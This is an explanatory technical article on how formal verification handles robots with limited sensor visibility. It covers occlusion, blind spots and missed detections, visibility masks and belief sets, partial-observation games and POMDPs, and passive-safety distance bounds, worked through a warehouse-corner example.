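# Verifying robots that cannot see everything: how limited visibility is modelled and what it does to safety proofs

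## What a robot can miss and what verification asks

Robots and automated vehicles choose their movements using sensor data, which is always incomplete. A laser scanner has a limited range, a camera has a limited field of view, and walls block both. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish that a machine behaves as its designers require. Engineers who apply it to robots first write a formal model, a description of the robot, its sensors and its surroundings that is precise enough to support proofs and calculations. They then try to prove that the robot in the model never causes a collision, or they calculate how likely one is. Limited visibility complicates this work because the model has to include people and objects that the robot's sensors have not detected.

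A warehouse robot driving along an aisle cannot see someone walking behind a tall shelf, and that person may step into the aisle just as the robot reaches the end of the shelf. In trials described in *OGM-CBF* (2024), a MiR100 wheeled warehouse robot carried one laser scanner covering 270° and drove at no more than 0.5 m/s. *OF-VO* (2020), a navigation method for robots that move among pedestrians, assumes an average walking speed of 1.5 m/s. At these speeds, the person moves three times as fast as the robot. The robot also cannot stop the instant a sensor detects someone, as *Look before you sweep* (2019) points out, so its software has to allow in advance for anyone who might come round the corner.

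### Ways of missing the person

Distance is the simplest limit on what a sensor can detect. In some of the MiR100 trials the experimenters cut the scanner's range to 5 m, and in others they let it reach 25 m. At the 5 m setting, the scanner does not detect a person 6 m away, even down an empty aisle. Angle matters as much, since a 270° scanner leaves out a quarter of the circle. Range and angle together bound the field of view, the region a sensor could cover if nothing stood in the way. Robots with several sensors often have fields of view that do not match. In the set-up of *OF-VO*, the camera covers a narrower angle than the laser scanner, so a moving obstacle can appear in the laser data but not in the camera image.

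A narrow field of view is most dangerous on robots that can travel in one direction while facing another. *SEAMLiS* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes exploring robots, such as small drones, that turn their sensor towards unmapped space to gather the most information. Meanwhile, the robot drifts sideways towards an obstacle outside its field of view. By the time the obstacle comes into view, the robot may be too close to brake, and a collision-avoidance controller that works well on visible obstacles may have no safe command left.

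Occlusion occurs when an object, a wall or a crest in the road hides part of the field of view, as the shelf in the warehouse does. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), on planning for automated vehicles, models a crest as a sensor range that shrinks as the road curves away. A blind spot, by contrast, is a region near the robot that no sensor covers. It comes from the robot's design, such as gaps between neighbouring sensors or a scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane and passes above a low pallet fork.

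*DeltaSeek* (2026) shows the practical difference between the two. It compares a camera on a robot's chassis with one on the wrist of its arm as they search a construction site for changes. An object behind a pallet stack was visible from only 16 of 240 chassis-camera poses, but the robot needed to reach only one of them. Other changes lay in a height band that the chassis camera could not see from any pose because of its mounting height, downward tilt, field of view and 5 m depth limit. Driving to another viewpoint can therefore overcome occlusion, though it adds distance, but it cannot fix a gap in coverage that comes from the robot's build. It is also less reliable when the hidden object is a person, who may walk out from behind a shelf before the robot reaches a better viewpoint.

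Fog, glare and dust degrade a sensor's data even when the sensor points the right way. *Limited Visibility and Uncertainty Aware Motion Planning for Automated Driving* (Taş and Stiller, 2018) lists bad weather and occlusion as causes of impaired perception in cities. In a warehouse, the cause might be dust or low sun through a loading door. Some degradation is obvious from the data because fewer laser pulses come back. But *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, describes signals from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors that worsen gradually or intermittently, producing false estimates that a simple threshold alarm does not catch.

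Finally, the perception software may fail to report a person who is in the open, within range and in good light, which is called a missed detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses the case of a stopped car ahead. A tracker stores past detections and compensates when the object detector briefly misses the car, but it drops the car after nine consecutive misses. According to a physics-based calculation, five further misses then lead to a crash, so single errors do little harm in this design but fourteen in a row cause a collision. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) lists causes such as neural networks that misclassify inputs unlike their training data and calibration errors that disrupt the merging of data from several sensors. Faults early in the processing chain also affect later stages.

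### Gaps that software can mark

Missed detections differ in kind from the other losses because software can usually work out where its view ends but not whom it has overlooked. Working out where the view ends is established engineering. *Categorized Grid and Unknown Space Causes for LiDAR-based Dynamic Occupancy Grids* (Jiménez-Bermejo, Godoy and colleagues, 2024) starts from a standard map that divides the surroundings into small squares. Each square has a weight for "occupied" and a weight for "free", and the remainder of a total of 1 is "unknown". The paper then labels the unknown squares by cause. A square may lie outside the field of view, return no valid laser data because of terrain or weather, or be hidden behind an obstacle. The labels also separate static obstacles from moving ones, since the space behind a building stays unknown until the vehicle itself moves, whereas the area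 hidden by a passing van moves with the van.

On such a map, the floor behind the warehouse shelf would be labelled "unknown, occluded by a static obstacle", and a rule to slow down near unknown squares would take effect. If the person is in plain view but the software fails and the map shows free floor where they stand, the rule has no label to act on and doesn't take effect. Jiménez-Bermejo and colleagues include two partial safeguards. They flag doubtful obstacles as unreliable, and they change clusters of occupied squares too small to trust back to "unknown" instead of "free". Both safeguards depend on the sensor having registered something.

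Much formal work sets the problem aside by assumption. Kim and colleagues assume that the robot correctly classifies free and occupied space inside the visible region, up to fixed margins. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* assumes that the vehicle detects every road user within its current sensor range. These assumptions are sensible ways to isolate the problem of hidden space, but a guarantee that relies on them does not cover a person the detector misses. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* lists, among the questions that come with autonomy, whether a robot can detect that one of its own sensors is working badly.

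*Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026), a roboticist's research statement, sorts these failures differently. Its categories are incomplete evidence (occlusion and future states), incomplete knowledge (novel objects and scarce training labels) and incomplete reliability (sensors that degrade or disagree). The statement does not mention range, angle or blind spots, but they fit most naturally under incomplete evidence because in each case the measurement is absent.

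| The person is... | Place in Mohan's division | Can software mark the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| beyond the scanner's range | evidence | yes, from the sensor's specification |
| outside its angle | evidence | yes, from the sensor's specification |
| in a blind spot | evidence | yes, from the robot's design |
| behind the shelf | evidence | yes, from the geometry of the scene |
| in dust or glare | reliability | sometimes; slow drift escapes notice |
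| in clear view but unreported | knowledge or reliability, depending on the cause | no |

The last row is hard to classify. A detector that fails on an unfamiliar sight, such as a worker carrying a large panel, lacks knowledge, and one that fails because of a corrupted camera lacks reliability. When the network misses an ordinary pedestrian for no evident reason, the failure does not clearly fit either category. Mohan comes closest to this case, warning that models working from incomplete input often produce overconfident hypotheses, which then mislead the planner. Adding sensors may not solve the problem either. Mohan reports that in 3D scene labelling, sensor failures and calibration drift can lower the scores of leading systems that combine camera and laser data by 5 to 16 percentage points on a standard quality measure.

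### What verification does

A verifier needs a model and a property. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the classical form of model, a transition system $(S, A, \rightarrow, I, AP, L)$. For the warehouse, each state in $S$ could record the robot's position and speed and the person's position. The actions $A$ are to speed up, hold speed or brake. The relation $\rightarrow$ lists which states may follow which under each action, $I$ contains the possible starting states, $AP$ is a list of elementary facts such as "robot and person touch", and $L$ assigns to every state the facts that are true in it. A behaviour is a sequence of states that starts in $I$ and follows $\rightarrow$. The property might be

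$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{touch},$$

where $\Box$ means "at every moment from now on" and $\neg$ means "not". Verification in the strict sense is a demonstration that every behaviour of the model has this property.

The relation $\rightarrow$ captures the person's freedom to act. From one state, the same robot action can lead to several successors, including one in which the person waits and another in which the person steps out, and the proof has to cover them all. The proof is useful only if the model includes the hidden person. If $I$ contains only states in which the space behind the shelf is empty, the proof may be easy but worthless at the real corner. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) found that some verification work ignored the robot's environment, and that other work assumed it was static and known beforehand.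 They also list sensor blind spots among the things that make modelling harder.

Model checking is the most common way to carry out the demonstration. A program explores all executions of a discrete model and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a specific sequence that breaks it. At the corner, a counterexample might be a sequence in which the robot is moving at full speed half a metre from the end of the shelf when the person steps out, and no braking option avoids contact. The exhaustive search takes a lot of memory. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a model of a domestic assistant robot that needed about 10,000 MB for each safety property.

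Testing checks a sample of behaviours instead. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) quotes Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 description of the limitation: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". The MiR100 completed its 20 trial runs successfully, but they covered only two layouts, one with small clutter and one with a large concave obstacle, so they provide little evidence of how the robot would handle a pedestrian at a corner. Simulation on a large computer can test billions of random scenarios, which are still a sample, though they can be a very good one. In a study that Luckcuck and colleagues cite, a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test. Field tests also have an advantage over proofs because they run on the actual machine. A proof applies to a model, and its conclusion may not hold where the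 model differs from the warehouse floor.

Most work on verifying robots with limited sight uses three methods. One is theorem proving, in which an engineer writes the model and the property as formulas and derives the property from the model by rules of logic, while software checks each step. Speeds and distances can stay as symbols, so one proof can hold for a range of robots. The usual language for moving machines is differential dynamic logic, which combines software decisions with continuous motion. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) mentions its use for trains, air traffic and ground robots.

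Reachability analysis computes a reachable set, which is all the states or positions that something could occupy at a particular time, within given bounds on its motion. According to *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025), safety follows if these sets contain no unsafe states.

Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each transition and computes how likely the property is to hold. It suits missed detections because they occur at some rate rather than in a fixed area of the map. But someone has to supply the probabilities, and Luckcuck and colleagues note that the calculation leaves out situations nobody foresaw.

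Azaiez and colleagues give some idea of how common these methods are. Of the 181 papers in their survey, 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving, while 21 stated their properties in a probabilistic logic. They included model checking and theorem proving in their search terms but not reachability analysis, so their counts can't be used to compare it with the other two. Only 31 of the papers applied a formal method to a robot component built on machine learning or similar techniques, as most modern object detectors are.

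### Sets that are too large on purpose

Exact reachable sets can be computed only in rare special cases, according to *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022). Engineers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible state and perhaps some impossible ones. Suppose the person could be anywhere behind the shelf and walks at no more than 1.5 m/s. After two seconds, every position they could have reached lies inside the hidden region widened by 3 m on all sides. If the robot's whole body stays outside that widened region for those two seconds, we can rule out contact with anyone from behind the shelf without knowing where they started or whether anyone was there.

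Widening the set by 3 m in all directions causes false alarms. The widened set includes much of the aisle on the robot's side, which a person could reach in that time only by walking through the shelf. A check against this set would reject harmless driving along the aisle and report a collision that could not happen, which specialists call a spurious counterexample. As *POLAR-Express* (2023) explains, programs commonly compute the set one time step at a time. Each step starts from the enlarged result of the one before, so the excess can grow as the forecast lengthens. Such a method is conservative, meaning that it may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one, as long as its assumptions hold.

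A set built on the 1.5 m/s figure is not an over-approximation, because that figure is an average. Many people walk faster, and someone jogging at 3 m/s could be 6 m from the starting point after two seconds. The designer needs an upper bound on speed, and a more generous bound makes the set larger.

Lost visibility can affect such a proof in two opposite ways. When a region drops out of view and the software marks it as unseen, there are more places where a person might start, so the reachable set grows and fewer robot motions stay clear of it. The proof remains sound, but the robot slows down or gets stuck. A missed detection shrinks the set instead, because it removes a position where someone is standing. The proof then goes through without any warning, but it applies to a warehouse that does not contain that person.

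## How unseen space is written into a formal model

Formal models can represent the unseen person behind the shelf in several ways. Some models record only which points are in view, or what each cell of a map contains. Others list the outputs the sensing software might produce or the situations that remain possible, and some assign a probability to each situation.

In a simplified version of the corner, the robot's scanner travels along the main aisle, 1 m from the face of the shelf. A cross-aisle opens at the end of the shelf, and people in it walk along a line 1 m beyond that end. When the scanner is $d$ metres short of the end, similar triangles show that it can see $1/d$ metres into the cross-aisle along that line. It sees 25 cm from 4 m away, 1 m from 1 m away, and 2 m from half a metre away.

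### Masks and maps

A visibility mask is a function $V$ with $V(q)=1$ if the point $q$ is visible and $V(q)=0$ otherwise. For a point at depth $y$ on the walking line, $V(q)=1$ exactly when $y \le 1/d$.

Zalev (2025), in *Optimal Trajectory Planning with Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering*, uses a mask to keep a parking car out of its own blind spots. The mask is a fixed picture of the sensors' field of view, drawn in the car's own coordinates, so it shifts and turns with the car. At each waypoint $k$ of a planned path, the planner adds the newly visible area to the area that the sensors have already swept:

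$$C_k(r) = C_{k-1}(r)\,\cup\,V\big(R_{\theta_k}(r-r_k)\big), \qquad U_k(r) = 1 - C_k(r).$$

Here $r$ is a point on the ground, $r_k$ and $\theta_k$ are the car's position and heading, and $R_{\theta_k}$ is the rotation between the two sets of coordinates. $C_k$ is the checked ground and $U_k$ is the unchecked ground. The planner tightens the limits on position and heading at each waypoint to keep the car's outline out of $U_k$.

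A fixed mask works for a blind spot but not for an occlusion, because the area hidden behind the shelf changes as the robot moves. *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu, 2014) instead gives each quantity in the model a formula that is true in exactly the states where the sensor can measure that quantity. In one of its examples, a robot that can measure its own position can also measure an obstacle's position when the obstacle is within 2 units of the robot in both directions. At the corner, the formula for the person's position would be $y \le 1/d$.

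A mask marks where a sensor could detect something, and a map with free, occupied and unknown cells also records what the sensor found there. If the scanner is 1 m from the shelf's end and gets no echo from the cross-aisle, the map marks the shelf as occupied, the first metre of the walking line as free, and everything deeper as unknown. Jiménez-Bermejo and colleagues' weighted grid is an elaborate version of such a map.

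Zalev's formula only adds to the checked area. This works for kerbs and parked cars, but a pedestrian can walk from unchecked ground onto ground that the sensors swept a moment earlier, making its "free" label out of date. The planner also starts with $C_0=1$ in a region around the car, which assumes that nobody is standing there. For moving people, the unknown region has to grow after each look by the distance that someone could have walked since.

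### Percepts that may take any value

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) leaves out the geometry. In its example, a robot searches a collapsed building for a survivor on a 3 × 3 grid. The decision program receives percepts, which are pieces of information from the sensing software, and here the percept is either "human seen" or "no human seen". Whenever the program requests a percept, the model supplies either value at random, and a model checker explores all the combinations.

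If the robot is on a square and perceives no human, the program records the square as empty and moves the robot to an unchecked one. A square is unchecked if the robot is not on it and the program has not recorded it as empty or as holding a human. The robot may leave once the program has recorded finding a human or has recorded every square as empty.

Because the percepts are unconstrained, the proofs concern only these records, which agent programmers call the program's beliefs. Dennis and colleagues check $\Box\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\text{bad}$, where $\mathbf{B}$ means "the program has recorded that", instead of $\Box\neg\text{bad}$ ("nothing bad ever happens"). For example, they verified that whenever the program concludes it can leave, it has recorded either a find or an empty area, which would hold even if the robot had driven past the survivor.

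To prove that the robot really finds the survivor, they had to assume that the percept "human seen" is true exactly when robot and human share a square, that the recorded position is the actual one, and that the human never moves. They point out that the proof fails without the last assumption. Zalev's checked area has the same weakness, but here it is an explicit condition of the theorem.

At the warehouse corner, the percept might be "person ahead". If the model lets the percept take any value at any time, it can be false even while someone stands in plain view, so the model covers the shelf, the dust and the missed detection. The model checker could confirm that the robot brakes whenever the percept is true, but not that the robot and person never touch, because in one of the runs it explores, the percept stays false until they collide.

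Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, fill this gap with explicit assumptions in temporal logic. They ask a model checker, NuXmv, to establish

$$\varphi_{\text{assumptions}} \Rightarrow \varphi_{\text{property}}.$$

Dennis and colleagues make assumptions about yes-or-no percepts, while Dinh and Holvoet make theirs one stage earlier, about outputs such as a measured distance. For the corner, one such assumption could be that whenever a person is within 2 m on a clear line of sight, the reported distance is at most 2 m. An engineer can test whether a detector meets this assumption.

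Dinh and Holvoet derived the assumptions for their example, a drone that inspects pylons, partly from their knowledge of the application and partly from counterexamples that NuXmv returned. Using an assumption to rule out a counterexample needs care, because it removes behaviour from the model, and the proof does not cover that behaviour if it can occur in the real world.

### The worlds that fit the observations

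A more general representation keeps every situation that the readings have not ruled out. Let a world be a complete description of the scene, including where the person is and how they will move. For an observation $O$, let $W(O)$ be the set of worlds the model allows that are consistent with $O$.

Suppose the walking line consists of three one-metre stretches, numbered outwards from the main aisle, with a dead end after the third. It holds at most one person, who moves at most one stretch per time step. At any one time step, there are four possibilities: nobody, or a person in stretch 1, 2 or 3. If the scanner covers stretch 1 and finds it empty, the set of possibilities becomes {nobody, 2, 3}.

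Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Integrating active sensing into reactive synthesis with temporal logic constraints*, give the rule for carrying such a set $B$ forward in time. After a move by the surroundings and a new observation $o$, the set becomes

$$B' = o \cap \{\,q' \mid \text{some } q \in B \text{ and some possible move lead to } q'\,\}.$$

Here $o$ stands for all the states that would look alike to the sensors. The software applies every move the model allows to each state in the current set, then deletes the results that are inconsistent with the new reading. At the corner, {nobody, 2, 3} first expands to {nobody, 1, 2, 3}, since a person in stretch 2 may have stepped forward. If the scanner again finds stretch 1 empty, the set returns to {nobody, 2, 3}. If it detects someone there, the set shrinks to {1}. If it gives no reading at that step, all four possibilities remain, so the earlier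 reading no longer rules any of them out.

### Why losing sight never verifies more plans

Call a plan verified if it is safe in every member of $W(O)$. Writing $\text{Safe}(w)$ for the plans that avoid contact in world $w$, the verified plans are

$$\text{Ver}(O) = \bigcap_{w \in W(O)} \text{Safe}(w).$$

Call an observation $O'$ coarser than $O$ if software could compute $O'$ from $O$ by discarding information, for instance by blanking out part of a scan. Every world consistent with $O$ is then also consistent with $O'$, so $W(O) \subseteq W(O')$. The central relation is that

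$$\text{Ver}(O') \subseteq \text{Ver}(O).$$

A plan in $\text{Ver}(O')$ is safe in every world in $W(O')$. Every world in $W(O)$ is also in $W(O')$, so the plan is safe in every world in $W(O)$ and belongs to $\text{Ver}(O)$. A plan verified when the robot sees less therefore stays verified when it sees more.

In the three-stretch model, suppose the robot is at the edge of the junction and has three plans. It can wait, cross quickly (occupying the junction at step 1 only) or cross slowly (occupying it at steps 1 and 2). The robot can see that the junction is empty, and the person stays in the cross-aisle.

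| Stretches in view, all empty | $W(O)$ | Verified plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | nobody, 3 | wait, cross quickly, cross slowly |
| 1 | nobody, 2, 3 | wait, cross quickly |
| none | nobody, 1, 2, 3 | wait |

A person in stretch 2 can reach the junction at step 2, which rules out the slow crossing, and a person in stretch 1 can reach it at step 1, which rules out both crossings. Some unseen stretches do not limit the robot's plans. A robot that could also see stretch 3 would have the same three plans as in the top row, because nobody in stretch 3 can reach the junction in time.

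The relation extends to plans that react to later readings. Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu require a controller to choose the same action after any two histories that look the same to the sensors. With better sensors, fewer histories look the same, so a controller built for the worse sensors still meets the requirement and simply ignores the extra detail. Fu and Topcu also use an intersection like the one above when they compute which actions are acceptable for a set $B$:

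$$\text{allow}(B) = \bigcap_{q \in B} \text{allow}(q),$$

where $\text{allow}(q)$ contains the actions that lead from $q$ to a state from which a robot with perfect sight could still guarantee its task. Each state added to $B$ can only remove actions.

A robot with a poor scanner may still have fewer collisions in practice if it drives more cautiously. The same cautious plan was available with the better scanner, but the planner chose a faster one.

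The relation holds only if the same assumptions produce both sets and no possible world is dropped from them. Treating unknown cells as free breaks the second condition, because it deletes every world in which a person stands in a stretch out of view. Suppose the scanner detects someone in stretch 1, so $W(O)$ is {1} and the only verified plan is to wait. A pallet truck then parks at the corner and blocks the view of the whole cross-aisle. The full set would be {nobody, 1, 2, 3}, and waiting would still be the only verified plan. If unknown cells count as free, however, $W(O')$ is {nobody} and all three plans are verified. Losing sight of the cross-aisle has added two plans, both of which can end in a collision with the person the scanner had just detected. The proof fails at the inclusion $W(O) \subseteq W(O')$, because world 1 is in $W(O)$ but not in $W(O')$.

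A missed detection also deletes a world that should have stayed in the set, even without this rule.

### Why an empty reading is not an empty aisle

Sets treat all remaining worlds alike, however likely or unlikely each one is. A belief adds this information as a probability distribution over the states the world may be in, given what the robot has observed. (Fu and Topcu use the word for the set itself.)

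Bayes' rule gives the effect of an empty reading. Let $p$ be the prior probability that a person is at a certain spot, and let $r$ be the probability that the detector reports a person who is there. If the detector never raises a false alarm, then after an empty reading

$$P(\text{person} \mid \text{nothing detected}) = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose $p = 0.1$. If the shelf hides the spot, the detector cannot report anyone there, so $r = 0$ and the result is $0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.1$, the same as before the reading. If the spot is in view and the detector finds 90% of people, then $r = 0.9$ and the result is $0.01/(0.01+0.9)$, or about 0.011. The scanner outputs "nothing detected" in both cases, but the probability that a person is there differs by a factor of about nine. Software that applies the second calculation to a hidden spot understates the risk by that factor, and software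 that marks the spot as free sets the risk to zero.

An empty reading from one place raises the probability that a person is elsewhere. If the prior probability is 0.05 for a person in a visible stretch and 0.05 for a person in a hidden one, an empty reading lowers the first to about 0.005 and raises the second slightly, to about 0.052. The overall probability of a person is then about 0.058, and more than nine tenths of that comes from the stretch the scanner cannot see.

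The example also shows that a set cannot represent how often a detector fails. A detector that finds 90% of people can miss someone, so the world with a person in it is consistent with an empty reading and stays in $W(O)$, even after ten empty readings in a row. A method based on sets can either keep the person in the set, in which case looking never clears any space, or assume that the detector never fails in open view. Kim and colleagues do the latter by assuming correct classification inside the visible region. A belief can take account of the detector's error rate, but someone has to supply that rate and the prior.

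### Games against the surroundings and their cost

So far, the sets have been used to check existing plans. In controller synthesis, a program searches for a plan, and researchers often model this as a two-player game with partial observation. The robot chooses its actions using only the sensor readings it has received, while the other player controls the surroundings, including where the hidden person walks. The robot wins if no run reaches an unsafe state, whatever the other player does.

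The standard solution is the subset construction, which turns the original game into one with full information. Each position in the new game is a set of original states that the robot cannot tell apart. An action leads from one set to several possible successors, one for each reading that might follow, according to the update rule above. A set is unsafe if any of its members is unsafe. The algorithm discards the unsafe sets, then repeatedly discards any set in which every available action might lead to a discarded one, until no more can be discarded. If the starting set remains, the robot has a winning strategy. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) proves that, for goals expressed in terms of the observations, the robot has a deterministic strategy that is certain to win the original game exactly when it has one in the new game.

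The difficulty is the number of sets, because a model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets. The four possibilities at the small corner give 15. If the person could be in any of 100 floor squares or absent, there are 101 possibilities and about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ subsets. Most of these may never arise in operation, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of states.

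Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu reduce the number of states by grouping them according to a few yes-or-no statements, such as "the obstacle is to the left of the robot". When the grouping is too coarse to give an answer, their program adds more statements and tries again. They tested it on a robot that must move from one room to another and stay there without hitting the walls or two moving obstacles. In the first case, the robot could measure one of its own coordinates only every other step. The program took 5.8 minutes and 17 rounds of refinement to find a winning strategy, in a model of 2,516 states.

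The second case added a visibility limit. The room the robot was in now determined which of the two obstacles it could see, and the unseen one could be anywhere its assumed motion allowed. The program again found a winning strategy, but it needed 21 rounds, 8,855 states and about 30 minutes. The extra limit multiplied the states by three and a half and the computing time by five. This is a single example on a small floor plan, and the growth is far below the theoretical worst case. But the paper names the subset construction as a possible bottleneck.

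The same work includes a test for whether limited visibility is the reason no strategy exists. The program solves the game again with every quantity observable. If the robot still loses, better sensors cannot help. If it wins, the statements the program needed to solve the game indicate what a new sensor must measure and how precisely. In the first room example, no statement contained a number with more than one decimal place, so a sensor reliable to one decimal place would be enough.

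The monotonicity argument also reduces how much an algorithm has to store. If a strategy is safe from a set of possible states, it is safe from every smaller set inside it, so the algorithm needs to store only the largest safe sets. A collection in which no set contains another is called an antichain, and *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* uses antichains to avoid building the whole subset game.

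Fu and Topcu avoid most of the computation in a different way. They first solve the much easier game in which the robot sees everything. The robot then follows that solution as long as the recommended actions are acceptable in every state it might be in. When they are not, it queries sensors until it has ruled out enough of those states to continue. Each query determines whether some statement is true, which rules out the states inconsistent with the answer. In the warehouse, the robot might query a ceiling camera to find out whether stretch 1 is occupied. If the available sensors meet a condition set out in the paper, the robot fulfils its task with probability 1. The method depends on the sensors existing and giving correct answers.

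### Partially observable Markov decision processes

When the model includes probabilities, the usual formalism is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a tuple $(Q, \mathsf{Act}, \mathsf{Sig}, \delta, q_0)$ of finite sets of states, actions and signals, a transition function and an initial state. For each state and action, $\delta$ gives a probability to every pair of a signal and a next state. At the corner, the states record where the robot and the person are, the actions are to speed up, hold speed or brake, and the signals are "person detected" and "nothing detected". The detector's 10% miss rate is included in $\delta$.

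After action $a$ and signal $s$, the belief $b$ changes to

$$b'(q') = \frac{\sum_{q} b(q)\,\delta(q,a)(s,q')}{\sum_{q''}\sum_{q} b(q)\,\delta(q,a)(s,q'')}.$$

This is Bayes' rule combined with a step of motion. The support of $b$ is the set of states to which $b$ gives a probability above zero, and the support follows the same move-and-delete rule as the sets above.

Finding good plans for a POMDP is hard even over a limited time. Fu and Topcu cite a result that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general algorithm for it is known. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that, with no time limit, no algorithm can decide for every planning problem of this type whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold.

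Their proof adapts a known result about probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine accepts some string with a probability above a threshold. The connection to planning is easiest to see for a robot with no sensors. Its plan is just a string of actions, so an algorithm that could always decide whether a good enough plan exists would also answer the question about strings. Madani and colleagues extend the result to several kinds of POMDP goal, including avoiding bad states, and to the corresponding approximation problems. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, attributes the difficulty to two ingredients, a time horizon that is infinite or has no fixed end and information about the state that is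 only probabilistic.

Whether the robot can keep the probability of contact at exactly zero depends only on which states are possible, so supports are enough to decide it. Belly and colleagues show that a POMDP and the version of it built from supports reach the same supports with positive probability, and contact is possible exactly when one of these supports contains a contact state. An algorithm can decide this question, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the model. Keeping the probability of contact below one in a million over unlimited operation is a weaker requirement, but it is harder to decide because it falls under the undecidability result.

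Supports do not work for every goal. Belly and colleagues give a two-state example in which the robot must eventually stop visiting one of the states. Calculating with supports yields a strategy that appears to succeed, although no successful strategy exists. They trace the failure to information that the robot loses over time and never recovers, and they construct exact algorithms for two classes of POMDP in which such losses cannot accumulate without limit. In the broader class, the robot learns the exact state again and again, with probability 1, whatever it does. A perfectly reliable gate that counted people in and out of the cross-aisle could let the robot learn the exact state whenever the count reached zero. The 90% detector could not, because no number of empty readings proves that the aisle is empty. Even in this class the wait can be long, since the robot is only guaranteed to have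 some chance of learning the exact state within $2^{|Q|}-1$ steps, where $|Q|$ is the number of states.

These hardness results concern the search for a plan, but a verifier usually starts with an existing control program. If the program has finite memory and the model is finite, fixing the program removes the robot's choices and leaves a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with known probabilities. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the probability that the robot ever reaches a collision state, though the number of states can still be very large.

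## What counts as safe when the robot sees only part of its surroundings

For most robots that share a floor with people, nobody can prove that the robot and a person will never touch, because someone can walk into a robot that is standing still. Verifiers therefore prove weaker properties, and their choice of property determines which collisions count as the robot's fault. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) defines four such properties for wheeled robots. Static safety covers obstacles that never move. Passive safety rules out collisions with moving obstacles while the robot is moving, and passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to stop. Passive orientation safety applies to robots with a limited view and exempts them from responsibility for some collisions with obstacles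 they had not seen.

### How the proofs are set up

Mitsch and colleagues work in differential dynamic logic and describe the robot and its surroundings as what they call a hybrid program. For moving obstacles, the program has the form

$$(ctrl_o;\ ctrl_r;\ dyn)^*.$$

The obstacle first takes any velocity up to a maximum $V$. The robot then makes a control decision, and both move for at most $\varepsilon$ seconds, the longest time between the robot's decisions. The star means that this cycle repeats any number of times. The robot can always brake at rate $b$, and it can stay put if it has already stopped. It can accelerate at rate $A$ along a new circular arc only if every obstacle is far enough away. The distance test for accelerating differs from one property to the next.

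Each safety theorem has the form

$$\varphi \rightarrow [\text{program}]\,\psi,$$

which means that if $\varphi$ holds at the start, $\psi$ holds after every possible run. A run may end at any moment, so $\psi$ holds throughout. The researchers carried out the proofs in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid programs. About 85% of the proof steps ran automatically, but people had to supply the crucial invariants, the statements that stay true from one cycle to the next. The bounds $V$, $b$, $A$ and $\varepsilon$ stay as symbols throughout.

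### Static and passive safety

Static safety requires the distance between the robot's position $p_r$ and any obstacle's position $p_o$ to stay above zero at all times. It presupposes that obstacles never move, which is reasonable for shelves. The robot may accelerate if the nearest obstacle is farther away than its stopping distance

$$D = \varepsilon v + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v+A\varepsilon)^2}{2b},$$

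where $v$ is its current speed. The first two terms give the distance it covers during one cycle of acceleration, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has then reached.

Passive safety lets obstacles move and requires a positive distance only while the robot is moving:

$$v \neq 0 \rightarrow \|p_r - p_o\| > 0.$$

A person who bumps into a stationary robot does not violate this property. The robot needs an upper bound on the person's speed but no information about where they intend to go. Its test becomes

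$$\|p_r - p_o\|_\infty > \frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{Vv}{b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon (v+V)\right).$$

Suppose the warehouse robot travels at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and decides at least every 0.2 s, while people move at no more than 1.5 m/s. Splitting the last term into the robot's share and the person's share gives four distances:

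| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $v^2/2b$ | the robot's braking distance from its current speed | 1.00 m |
| $Vv/b$ | the person's movement during that braking | 1.50 m |
| $(A/b+1)(A\varepsilon^2/2+\varepsilon v)$ | the robot's movement during one cycle of acceleration, plus the extra braking distance from the speed it gains | 0.63 m |
| $(A/b+1)\,\varepsilon V$ | the person's movement during that cycle and the extra braking time | 0.45 m |

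The distance to a person must therefore exceed 3.58 m, while the distance to a shelf need only exceed 1.63 m. If the person's assumed maximum speed is raised to 3 m/s to allow for a jogger, the required distance rises to 5.53 m.

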